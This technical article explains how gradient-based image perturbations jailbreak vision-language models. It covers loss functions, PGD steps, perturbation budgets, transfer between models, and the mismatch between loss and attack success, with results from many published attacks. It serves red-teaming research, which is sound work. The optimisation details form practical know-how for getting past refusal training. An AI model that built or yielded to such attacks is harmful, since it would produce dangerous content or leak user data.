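# Why gradient-based adversarial attacks on vision-language models succeed or stall

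## How an image is optimised against a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Assistants that describe photographs, read screenshots or answer questions about charts use these models. Developers train most VLMs to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safety training should have made it refuse. Some jailbreaks rely only on clever wording, but a gradient-based attack calculates changes to an image. It starts from an ordinary picture or random noise, computes whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would make a forbidden answer more probable, changes all the pixels accordingly, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If the attack starts from an ordinary picture and the changes are small, the result looks like the original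 with faint grain.

Researchers have published such attacks since 2023, largely to find out how reliable a model's refusals are. The attacks often succeed, but progress can stop for a thousand steps and then resume, and an image that defeats one model may have no effect on another. The way a model processes an image before producing text helps explain why.

### The parts of the model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), typically one for each small patch of the picture. A projector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors together with the user's text and writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In symbols close to those of *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction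 for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), with image $I$, text $t$ and reply $y$:

$$X = E(I), \qquad Z = P(X), \qquad y = M([Z, t])$$

So the language model receives the picture as a series of extra vectors, in the same form as the words in its input. Whoever controls the pixels therefore controls part of that input, and can fill it with vectors that don't correspond to any word. The language model may not have been trained on pictures. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes attaching a ready-made encoder to GLM-5.2, a large text-only model, by training only the projector.

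Refusals come mainly from the training of the language model. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers start with a model that merely continues text and give it instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. Many add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. For the VLMs of 2023, nearly all of this training used text and took place before developers connected an image encoder. Newer models have not closed the gap completely. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier VLMs and found that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harmful intent expressed in images. Its attacks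 use no gradients, so the finding concerns what the models learned to refuse and does not establish how easily a gradient-based search could get around those refusals.

### Why pixels and not words

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, that give the rate at which an output changes when that number changes slightly. Every operation between a pixel and the probability of a word in the reply is smooth enough to have such a slope, and a single backward pass computes the slopes for every pixel value at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 slopes, one for each red, green and blue value.

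Text can't be adjusted in small steps the way an image can, because each token is an entry in a fixed list. An attacker can compute a gradient for the vector that represents "cat", but moving that vector slightly towards "dog" produces a vector that matches no token. A search over text therefore has to use the gradient as a hint about which whole tokens to swap, then check whether the swap helped.

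Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM. They gave both attacks the same goal, 5,000 iterations and 32 token positions in the model's input. The text attack needed about twelve times the computation and still reached a worse objective value than the image attack, even when they allowed only very small changes to the image. This may be partly because the image can take more values, about $10^{362507}$ by their count, against at most $10^{128}$ for 32 words from a dictionary of ten thousand. But a larger space is not necessarily easier to search, and they add that better text methods might narrow the gap.

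### The number that the search lowers

Ideally an attacker would compute the gradient of "this answer is harmful". That is a verdict which a judge (a classifier, another language model or a person) passes on a finished text, and it has no slope with respect to the pixels. The usual substitute is a target response, a piece of text fixed in advance, whose probability the attack tries to raise. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up token by token:

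$$L(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p\,(y_k \mid x, q, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ is the user's request, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the target tokens, and $y_{<k}$ are the target tokens before the $k$-th. Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is 2.30 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 3.10. If a change to the image raises the first probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.71.

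The term $y_{<k}$ represents the target tokens before position $k$. When the attack scores the fifth token, it supplies the correct first four, whether or not the model would have written them. This technique, called teacher forcing, lets one forward pass score the whole target, whereas generating the text would need a pass for every token. But the loss then measures how readily the model continues a text that is already under way, which is easier than starting it.

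Targets differ a good deal between papers. Carlini's group aims only at the beginning of the reply, because a model that has started on harmful text tends to go on with it. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, use opening lines in which the model agrees to the request. The attack of Qi and colleagues is odder. Its targets are 66 derogatory sentences, and no request accompanies them during the optimisation:

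$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p\,(y_i \mid x)$$

One attack optimises an image to make a few harmful sentences likely. It draws on prompt tuning, in which adjusting a frozen model's input can do nearly as much as retraining the model. The sentences serve as examples of a "jailbroken" model's output, and the hope is that an image that makes them likely will also make other harmful answers likely.

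### One step, and one pixel

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to test image classifiers, as a many-step version of an older attack that takes one large jump. It remains the usual benchmark for adversarial defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Against a classifier the attacker wants to raise the loss on the correct label. A jailbreak lowers the loss on a chosen target, so the sign flips:

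$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(s)} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(s)})\right)\right)$$

One step goes as follows. The current image passes forward through encoder, projector and language model, together with the text, and out comes the loss on the target response. A backward pass then carries the gradient from that loss to the pixels, while the model's weights stay as they are. The attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient and moves the pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. Finally $\Pi$, the projection, pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ sets how far is too far: no pixel may differ from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. A pixel must also stay within the valid range from 0 to 1. With $x^{(0)}$ for the original image and $u$ for the proposed one, the projection consists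 of two clips:

$$\Pi(u) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x^{(0)} + \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\left(u - x^{(0)}\right)\right)$$

Take a step of 1/255 and a budget of 32/255, and follow the red value of one pixel that starts at 100 on the familiar scale from 0 to 255. The budget allows it anything from 68 to 132. Suppose the first gradient is +0.0004, so that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The sign is positive and the pixel moves down to 99. A gradient of +0.4 would have moved it to 99 as well. If the sign stays positive, the pixel reaches 68 after 32 steps, and there the clip takes over:

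| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | Proposed value | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | + | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | + | 98 | 98 |
| 33 | 68 | + | 67 | 68 |
| 34 | 68 | − | 69 | 69 |

Under the budget, a pixel that starts at 250 could rise to 282, but the scale ends at 255, so it can move up by only 5 and down by 32.

At this step size, any pixel can cross its whole permitted range in 64 steps. Qi and colleagues run 5,000, so distance can't explain the length of the run. All 150,528 values move at once, each following a slope calculated before the others moved, so the search has to keep correcting itself.

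A step of 1/255 is also the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. If an attack starts from such a file and moves in these steps, saving the result doesn't alter it. Qi and colleagues chose this step size because it is the smallest unit, and found that larger steps worked equally well. Other attacks let pixels take values in between, which have to be rounded when the image is saved. Bailey and colleagues round at the end, whereas Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, add a little noise during the search so that the effect survives rounding.

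Papers use the name PGD loosely, so comparing two "PGD attacks" can easily mean comparing two different update steps. Bailey and colleagues multiply the gradient by a learning rate, so pixels with steeper slopes move further. Liu and Lao build their universal image with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable, and compute the pixels with a function whose output stays in the valid range. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) gives the update with the raw gradient and a step of 1/255. Taken literally, this would move the example pixel by only 0.0004 of a brightness level, so either their gradients are much larger than the example's or their code uses the gradient's sign instead.

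The appropriate budget depends on who has to be fooled. A third party who plants an image in somebody else's conversation wants it to look innocent. A user who deliberately jailbreaks a model doesn't need to disguise the image, so Bailey and colleagues regard the unlimited case as the relevant one for jailbreaks. Small changes can still be enough. In their jailbreak tests, an unmodified picture of the Eiffel Tower got a harmful answer to 4% of requests. This rose to 8% at a budget of 2/255, which allows a change of up to two brightness levels per pixel, then to 76% at 4/255 and 92% at 8/255.

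### Many requests, several models

An attacker can optimise an image for one request and start afresh for the next. A universal image is one that works for many different requests, and the way to get it is to sum the loss over many of them. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, sum over models as well:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log p_m\,(y_n \mid x, q_n)$$

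where $n$ runs over pairs of request and target response, and $m$ over the attacked models. Nobody computes the full sum at every step. Qi and colleagues draw 8 of their 66 sentences each time, as many as fit into the memory of one 80-gigabyte processor, and note that smaller batches can make the search unstable. Liu and Lao draw a single question from a pool of 60. The search therefore follows an estimate of the gradient that changes from one step to the next, even where the image has hardly changed.

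Summing the loss over requests works well when the goal is simple. Bailey and colleagues trained an image on instructions from a set of 52,000 to make the model answer any instruction with one fixed sentence. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, the model gave exactly that sentence for all 1,000 held-out test instructions.

Papers use "transferability" for both success on new requests and success on new models, so the two are easy to confuse. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) distinguishes prompt-level from model-level transferability. Schaeffer and colleagues use more convenient terms. They call an image universal if it draws harmful answers to diverse requests from the attacked model, and they say it transfers if it does so on models it was not optimised against.

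The distinction matters because attackers don't always have access to the model's weights. Everything so far describes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients through them. Companies with closed models keep the weights private, but an attacker can optimise the image on one or more open models, called surrogates, and then try it on the closed model. This works far less often than attacking the surrogate itself. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an intermediate case, an attack that computes gradients through the vision encoder alone. This saves most of the computation and requires no access to the language model's weights, but such an attack must target the encoder's output because it cannot compute how changes to the pixels affect the probability of a target response.

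### The first attacks and the models they broke

Researchers had attacked classifiers with adversarial images for a decade before they used them against chatbots. Qi and colleagues posted their attack on vision-language models in June 2023, Carlini and colleagues posted theirs within weeks, and Bailey and colleagues posted theirs in September.

The visual attack of Qi and colleagues became the baseline for much of the later work, where it is labelled VAE, VAE-JB or VAJM. They started from a photograph of a panda, with budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, or from noise with no budget. In the main test, they paired the images with 40 harmful requests and read ten sampled answers to each. For requests about violence or crime, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers 50.1% of the time with the plain panda and 87.3% with the image at 32/255. This increase was surprising because none of the 66 training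 sentences had anything to do with giving such instructions. However, MiniGPT-4 had little safety training to overcome, since it already complied half the time with the plain panda. A version of LLaVA built on the more carefully trained LLaMA-2-Chat is the harder test. On a benchmark of prompts that invite toxic continuations, the attack raised its share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether refusal training holds up in the worst case. They started from random noise, set no meaningful limit on the size of the change and allowed at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, though success meant only that a chosen toxic phrase appeared somewhere in the reply. The mean size of the change was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the others. That is a factor of three to five, although they call LLaVA ten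 times more vulnerable.

Bailey and colleagues broadened the goal to "image hijacks", which are images that make the model behave as the attacker chooses. A hijack can jailbreak the model, but it can also make the model leak the user's text or insist that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They worked with a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat.

All these models were built for research from existing parts. MiniGPT-4 connected an existing image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model that had learned to refuse requests from recorded ChatGPT conversations. It joined them with a Q-Former, which condenses the image into a fixed number of vectors, and kept both the encoder and Vicuna frozen. LLaVA used a single linear layer as its projector. The main experiments of Qi and colleagues used language models with 13 billion parameters.

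The open models of 2026 keep the three parts but build them differently. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with up to 235 billion parameters. The developers first trained only the projector for a short phase, then trained the encoder, projector and language model together on more than two trillion tokens. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. The Granite models use a variant of it, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026). According to *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), that model's developers tried DeepStack but left it out after it sped up training without a meaningful gain on benchmarks.

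None of this stops gradients from flowing from the output words back to the pixels. With DeepStack, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of contributions from several routes. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* still concludes that current VLMs are vulnerable to adversarial changes in images. But the numbers from 2023, such as 500 steps or a budget of 8/255, describe small models with inherited safety training and are not reliable estimates for a model like Qwen3-VL. Some variants of Qwen3-VL also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the first words of the reply are probably a less natural target than they were for LLaVA.

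### Two kinds of stall

An attack can stall in two ways. It stalls in loss when the loss stops falling for many steps, and it stalls in success when the share of harmful answers stops rising for many steps, whether or not the loss is still falling.

A loss curve can flatten because the search has finished or because it is stuck. On small image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a few steps, and runs from many random starting points ended at nearly the same value. This suggests that the search had got about as far as gradients could take it. On MiniGPT-4, the loss falls slowly and levels off only near step 5,000, where Qi and colleagues stop. In output-only attacks on VLMs, Li and colleagues report oscillating gradients and premature plateaus. They attribute these to gradient conflict, in which the direction that favours the target response opposes the direction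 in which the model attends to its safety instructions.

The clearest early sign of a stall in success comes from Bailey and colleagues. Their jailbreak images succeeded on 92% of test requests when the budget, the maximum change to each pixel, was 8/255 or 16/255, and on 90% at 32/255. With no limit, success fell to 64%, even though an unlimited search can reach every image that a limited one can, so its lowest available loss cannot be higher. Their attack that forces one fixed sentence still scored 100% with no limit. Producing the target text is the whole goal of that attack, whereas the jailbreak's target is only a compliant opening line, and the attacker needs the harmful answer that should follow. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the unlimited images overfit, so that the model produces the opening line and then fails to answer the question. The comparison rests on 100 requests and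 one selected image per budget, but a fall from 90% to 64% is too large to be explained by the choice of requests alone. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, later reported the same mismatch between loss and success within single runs, where the images with the lowest loss were often not the ones that worked.

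Whether an attack has stalled can depend on how success is defined. Liu and Lao passed their universal images through a second network that spreads the effect over ordinary photographs. The resulting images disturbed 66.4% of the replies they collected, but only 0.756% of the replies contained any trace of the content they were trying to plant.

Gradient conflict, noisy batches or a badly chosen step can explain why a loss stops falling, but not why the number of harmful answers stops rising while the loss keeps falling. Explaining that requires examining the target response and the judge. If the suspected overfitting is real, a fix that gets a stalled loss falling again may even lower the success rate.

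## Why a lower loss does not always mean a more successful attack

Under teacher forcing, the loss measures how probable each token of one fixed wording is, given the correct earlier tokens. For the attack to succeed, the model must start complying without those tokens and then stay on the topic of the request. Changes to the image can therefore lower the loss by making the fixed wording more probable, without making a harmful answer more likely.

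Take a target response of ten tokens and two images:

| Image | Probability of first token | Probability of each later token | Loss | Probability of the exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.20 + 0.09 = 1.29 | 27% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 + 2.01 = 2.11 | 12% |

A search that keeps the image with the lower loss will keep A, even though the model begins to comply three times as often when shown B. A's lower loss correctly reflects that the model produces the exact ten-token target more often with A. But when the model departs from the target with B, it has usually already begun to comply, and a compliant answer in other words may serve the attacker just as well.

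Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which widens the difference because the model always writes its most probable token. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.6 under image A, the attack fails every time. Under image B, the model writes the whole target every time, because a token with a probability of 0.8 is always the most probable.

A search can easily end up with high probabilities for the later target tokens but a low one for the first. If the nine later tokens start at a probability of 0.5 each, raising them all to 0.99 lowers the total loss by 6.15, whereas raising the first token's probability from 0.3 can lower it by at most 1.20.

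### Replies that never start

This problem first became clear in attacks on text. One such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless tokens, to append to a request. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) examined suffixes that failed despite a low loss. The loss was much higher on the first token of the target response than on the later ones, so the model opened with a refusal and kept refusing. They attribute this to exposure bias, the mismatch between teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct earlier tokens, and generation, where it continues from its own.

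In Liao and Sun's data, suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, but the one with the lowest loss often failed when others succeeded. GCG returns only the lowest-loss suffix, which worked for 20% of 30 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When Liao and Sun tried every candidate the search had produced, at least one worked for 77% of the requests. Some of that increase comes from making so many attempts, but the successes were not rare, since they found about 12,000 working suffixes for each request they broke.

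In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same mismatch, which they call token shift. They sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps of a GCG run, and the most successful one did not have the lowest loss. To correct for this, they give early tokens more weight. In the example above, doubling the weight of the first token reverses the order, with losses of 2.50 for A and 2.22 for B. They also add a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ for refusal phrases, where $p$ is the probability of the phrase's tokens. The penalty is close to zero when refusals are improbable and grows as they become likely. Refusals are easier to describe in a formula than harmful answers because they vary less.

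Experiments on the internals of text models support the emphasis on the opening of the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that blocking the flow of information from the suffix to the tokens just before the reply stopped the model from opening with an affirmative word, and the attacks consistently failed.

The token-level evidence is weaker for VLMs. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B using 200 photographs and a harmless target caption, "A coconut." It reports that the loss fell to nearly zero while the model went on describing the photographs correctly. It also reports that "coconut" ranked 3,488th among the possible next tokens, even with "A" supplied. The reported loss and rank can't both be right, because a token with that rank has a probability of at most 1/3,488 and a loss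 of at least 8.16, which puts the average over the caption's three tokens at 2.7 or more.

The rank was also identical for every photograph, attacked or clean, so the measurement probably didn't depend on the image. For 38 of the 47 images whose first-stage loss fell below 0.5, the target word did appear in a freely written caption. Arokiaraj and colleagues also found that the attack made the correct first token less probable, which would fit the pattern in text models, but this figure comes from the same token-level analysis as the impossible rank.

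### Replies that start and then fail

More weight on the first token helps only if a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer. Write $s$ for the event that the reply begins with the target opening. Then:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(s)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid s) + P(\text{not } s)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{not } s)$$

Minimizing the usual loss raises $P(s)$ but does not take either conditional probability into account. If the images that make the opening most likely also make a useful continuation less likely, the attack can succeed less often even as the loss falls. This would explain why Bailey and colleagues' unlimited images succeeded less often than their limited ones.

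In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four text models and labelled the answers by hand. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete or unfaithful answers replaced them, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. An unfaithful answer might treat the request as a joke or change the subject.

They then wrote the target opening into the reply themselves, which sets the loss to zero without any search. The failure rate stayed high, which is strong evidence that a better optimiser would not have made that objective work. Choosing a better opening did help. Llama-3, for instance, tends to begin with "Here" rather than "Sure", so a target that begins with "Sure" is needlessly hard to reach. When Zhu and colleagues picked openings for each model that were easy to produce and tended to lead to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16%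 to 70%.

A lenient judge can hide the gap between a low loss and a successful attack. An automated judge reported a success rate of almost 40% on Gemma-2, compared with 10% under manual labeling, because judges often accepted answers that began compliantly but then gave nothing useful.

The weakness of a fixed opening is clearest in diffusion VLMs. Whereas an ordinary VLM writes from left to right, a diffusion VLM starts with a row of blanks, predicts every position at once and fills the row in over many rounds, using the text on both sides of each blank. *GPO-V* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which these models refuse. In immediate refusal, end-of-text markers fill the reply from back to front, and a refusal then appears at the beginning. In progressive refusal, the reply starts out compliant and turns into a refusal as the unsafe content emerges.

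Forcing a model to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is" can therefore achieve very little. When Pan and colleagues forced the opening to a probability of 100%, the two models they tested, LLaDA-V and LaViDA, gave harmful answers to between 1.1% and 11.1% of requests. They call fixed-opening methods moderately effective, but these rates are lower than that suggests.

An alternative method lowers the probability of refusal words and end markers at every position in an early round, and makes a few connecting words likely at chosen positions. Its attack success rate was 79.5% to 93.2%. When the method only suppressed refusals, the model refused immediately, using words outside the suppressed list. When it only promoted the connecting words, the model complied at first and refused later.

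Minimising the suppression term as printed would make compliant words less likely, so the description here follows the paper's prose instead. The main results come from changing the encoder's output vectors, not the pixels. The tests of images across models did use pixel changes, and success there was 65.4% to 72.1%. The baseline only forces the opening of the reply, whereas an image optimised for the same opening might also change the rest.

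### The best images in a band of losses

MLAI, a multi-loss attack introduced by Hao and colleagues in 2024, exploits the mismatch between loss and success. It starts from a generated picture that matches the subject of the request, such as a business meeting for a request about fraud. It then optimises the picture with a budget of 32/255, saving intermediate results. Hao and colleagues found that success peaked within a band of losses rather than at the minimum, so the attack uses several images from that band. Averaged over 13 kinds of request, it succeeded 77.75% of the time on MiniGPT-4, compared with 41.56% for the visual attack of Qi and colleagues and 32.71% for the text alone.

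They explain the band by flat minima. A flat minimum is a low point where the loss stays low in the surrounding area; at a sharp minimum, a small change makes it rise steeply. New requests shift the loss surface a little, so an image in a flat area should go on working while one at a sharp minimum fails. The attack fits a straight line to the 20 nearest points on each side of the minimum and sets the band from the two slopes:

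$$\Theta = \left(\left\lceil \frac{k_l}{K} \right\rceil \rho,\ \left\lceil \frac{k_r}{K} \right\rceil \rho\right)$$

Here $k_l$ and $k_r$ are the slopes, $K$ is a reference slope and $\rho$ is set to 6. Steeper slopes give a wider band and therefore more images.

Hao and colleagues conclude that flat minima need fewer images, as they should if the explanation holds, but their curves show the opposite. Success almost stopped rising at about five images for illegal activity and hate speech, which have sharp minima by their measure, but kept rising until about nine for legal opinions and financial advice, which have flat minima. Those last two subjects are also a poor test, because even without any image, MiniGPT-4 gave answers that counted as harmful to 75% and 84% of the requests.

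A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that several images give the attacker several tries. The success rate of Qi and colleagues' visual attack varied across the 13 kinds of request. With nine independent tries at those rates, the chance of at least one success would average about 80% across the 13 kinds, slightly above MLAI's result. Tries with related images are not independent, so they would gain less. Still, Hao and colleagues observed that images with different losses worked on different individual requests, which is when extra tries help.

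The proposed defence gives a rough idea of how much the extra images matter. It deletes any image that closely resembles an earlier one, leaving the attacker with roughly one try, and it cut success on MiniGPT-4 by 22.99%. The remaining success rate is between 54% and 60%, depending on whether the cut is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. This is still well above 41.56%, so something other than repetition also helps, most likely the matching starting pictures. Flat minima may contribute too, but testing this would require images with equal loss and different flatness, and the experiments vary the number of images instead.

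### Starting from harmless text

*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between loss and attack success to the text that the attack gives the model during optimisation. In Qi and colleagues' attack, that text comes from the derogatory target sentences and is often abusive itself. The attack therefore optimises the image to make the model continue abusive text, which is a different task from making it answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

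In a test of how much the supplied text contributes, two models were given the beginnings of sentences together with an ordinary image. Almost none of their continuations of the mildest beginnings were harmful, but about 20% of their continuations of the most toxic ones were. Part of the older attack's low loss therefore comes from the target sentences rather than the image.

Their change to the loss is small. The targets $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are still toxic tokens, but the text supplied before each one comes from a harmless sentence $b_1,\dots,b_N$. With $x$ for the image:

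$$L_{\text{b2t}}(x) = -\sum_{k} \log p\,(t_k \mid b_{<k}, x)$$

In the new loss, every target token is a toxic word that directly follows harmless text. After "Humans need", for example, the image has to make an insult likely even though nothing in the sentence leads up to it. Used alone, this loss would produce strings of insults, so the attack uses it in only 10% or 20% of steps and the ordinary continuation loss in the rest.

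Both versions used a budget of 32/255. The table gives success on LLaVA-1.5 for AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that rarely contain abusive language:

| Judge | Ordinary image | Continuation loss | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.9% | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 15.9% | 47.5% |
| Perspective API | 0.1% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Detoxify | 0.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% |

The mixed loss has a higher success rate under all four judges, but the measured rate differs between them by a factor of more than four. Perspective and Detoxify detect abusive language, so they would count an insult as a success even if it didn't answer the request, and would miss politely worded criminal instructions. The gains under Llama Guard and GPT-4o are better evidence, but these two judges check for unsafe content and not specifically for whether the answer would help the person asking.

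The explanation predicts little improvement on prompts that are already toxic. This held on LLaVA-1.5, where the Perspective figure rose only from 63.8% to 64.2%. On InstructBLIP, however, it rose from 51.6% to 75.0%, so the mixed loss must do more than supply the missing switch. Using the mixed loss for a larger share of the steps also made InstructBLIP's replies more aggressive and less fluent.

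*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits the same criticism. They used the attack of Qi and colleagues to create an image on Qwen2-VL-7B, a more recent model, then tested the image on that same model. The model gave harmful answers to 18.41% of 315 requests without the attack and to 0.95% with it.

### Scoring meaning instead of exact words

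Some attacks drop the target text and instead change the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely they spread over the possible tokens. UltraBreak, a method from Cui and colleagues, keeps a target but doesn't require its exact wording. Suppose the target begins with "Sure" and the model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.05. The usual loss on that token is 3.0, although the model is about to comply.

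UltraBreak works with embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model. At each position it averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, to get a vector $\mu_t$. It compares the direction of that vector with a mixture of the target's embeddings from the same position onwards:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \cos\Big(\mu_t,\ \sum_{j \ge t} w_{t,j}\,e_j\Big)\right)$$

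Here $e_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th target token, with a little noise added, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ sum to 1. If "Certainly" and "Sure" have similar embeddings, the loss is now small. The weights adapt during the search to favour the target tokens that best match the current prediction, and a temperature setting controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. The calculation still gives the model the earlier target tokens, so it allows different wording but does not remove the mismatch between this supplied text and the model's own output.

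To compare the two losses, Cui and colleagues took partly optimised images, moved them along two random directions in pixel space and plotted the loss on a 30 by 30 grid. The usual loss gave a jagged surface with scattered low points, while the semantic loss gave a smoother one with its low points close together. These plots are only suggestive, because two directions are a tiny sample of an image's dimensions and the losses have different ranges. The semantic loss can't exceed 2, but the usual loss has no upper limit and can produce much taller spikes.

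At a temperature of zero, the loss depends only on the current target token, and its surface is almost as jagged as before. Raising the temperature makes the surface steadily smoother, but at very high temperatures the search drifts towards words that are easy to make likely and unrelated to the request. A smoother surface therefore makes the loss easier to lower, but doesn't ensure that lowering it makes the attack more successful.

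UltraBreak also moves, rotates and rescales the image at random during optimisation and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Success on Qwen2-VL-7B, the model it optimises against, shows how these parts interact:

| Version | SafeBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Usual loss instead of the semantic loss | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Semantic loss without adaptive weights | 68.3% | 47.5% |
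| Semantic loss without the image constraints | 89.8% | 63.3% |

The semantic loss beats the usual exact-wording loss only with the adaptive weights. Without them, it does worse on both sets of requests, so whether rewarding similar meaning helps depends on which meanings the formula counts as similar.

### Rewarding answers that a judge counts as harmful

The most direct remedy is to let the model answer and reward the answers that a judge finds harmful. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, do this for text models. They call the fixed-target objective inconsistent, because improving it need not improve the attack, and even a perfect optimiser could end with a failure. Their own objective is the expected reward over the answers the model would actually give:

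$$\max_x \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

A judge model supplies $R(y)$, a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful the answer $y$ is. The attack never has to compute a gradient through the judge. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, samples $K$ answers and uses the gradient of their probabilities:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R(y_i) - \bar{R}_{-i}\right)\nabla_x \log p\,(y_i \mid x)$$

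The term $\bar{R}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers. If four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the harmful answer, which scored 0.9, gets a weight of +0.8 and each of the others gets −0.27. The attack therefore makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless ones less likely, regardless of their wording. The fixed-target objective is the special case in which the only sample is the prepared reply and its reward is always 1.

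With GCG as the search method, this raised success on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 73%. With a version of PGD adapted to text, the increase was smaller, from 57% to 69%, and on Llama 2 7B it was only from 17% to 22%. In one run on Llama 3, the loss on the fixed target fell at first. After about 17 steps, the model's most probable answer became harmful, and from then on the fixed-target loss rose while the attack kept succeeding. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer (2025)* likewise concludes that successful text jailbreaks on VLMs do more than force a compliant first word.

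An aligned model almost never gives a harmful answer at the start of an attack, so there is nothing to reward. Geisler and colleagues therefore add the prepared reply to the samples, and later the most likely harmful answer found so far. Adding only a random answer to the prepared reply barely raised the success rate, from 35% to 36%. Most of the increase came after they included the harmful answer already found and the model's most probable answer.

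Much of the benefit also came from choosing between candidates. GCG proposes 512 changed suffixes at each step and keeps the best. Random changes selected using the new objective beat standard GCG, and the old gradient worked well as long as the new objective was used for selection. PGD on an image normally proposes one update at each step, so the GCG results may overstate how much the same objective would help image attacks. The GCG version also used the same judge for the reward and the final evaluation, so answers could score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes, though a check of random examples found no systematic problem.

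For VLMs, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025) use judged answers less directly in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*. They sample 20 answers from MiniGPT-4 to each of a set of harmful requests, have GPT-4 judge them, and record the share that are harmful. They then train a small network to predict that share from MiniGPT-4's hidden states, the vectors it computes while producing an answer. The attack uses PGD to change the image so that the predicted share rises. This objective is smooth, needs no target wording, and doesn't require new answers at every step.

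The predictor's output is still a substitute for measuring harmful answers directly. Xu and colleagues trained the predictor on requests paired with one ordinary panda picture, and an optimised image may produce hidden states unlike any in that training data. The predicted success could then rise without a matching rise in harmful answers, which is the same problem the original loss had.

Success rates estimated from judged answers are also noisy. Xu and colleagues estimated the success rate for one request ten times. The results ranged from 0% to 80% with 5 answers per estimate, and from 37.5% to 60% with 40. Chance alone would produce about this much variation, since the estimate for an input that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 22 percentage points with 5 answers and 8 with 40. An attack that compares two images using only a few answers each will often keep the worse one.

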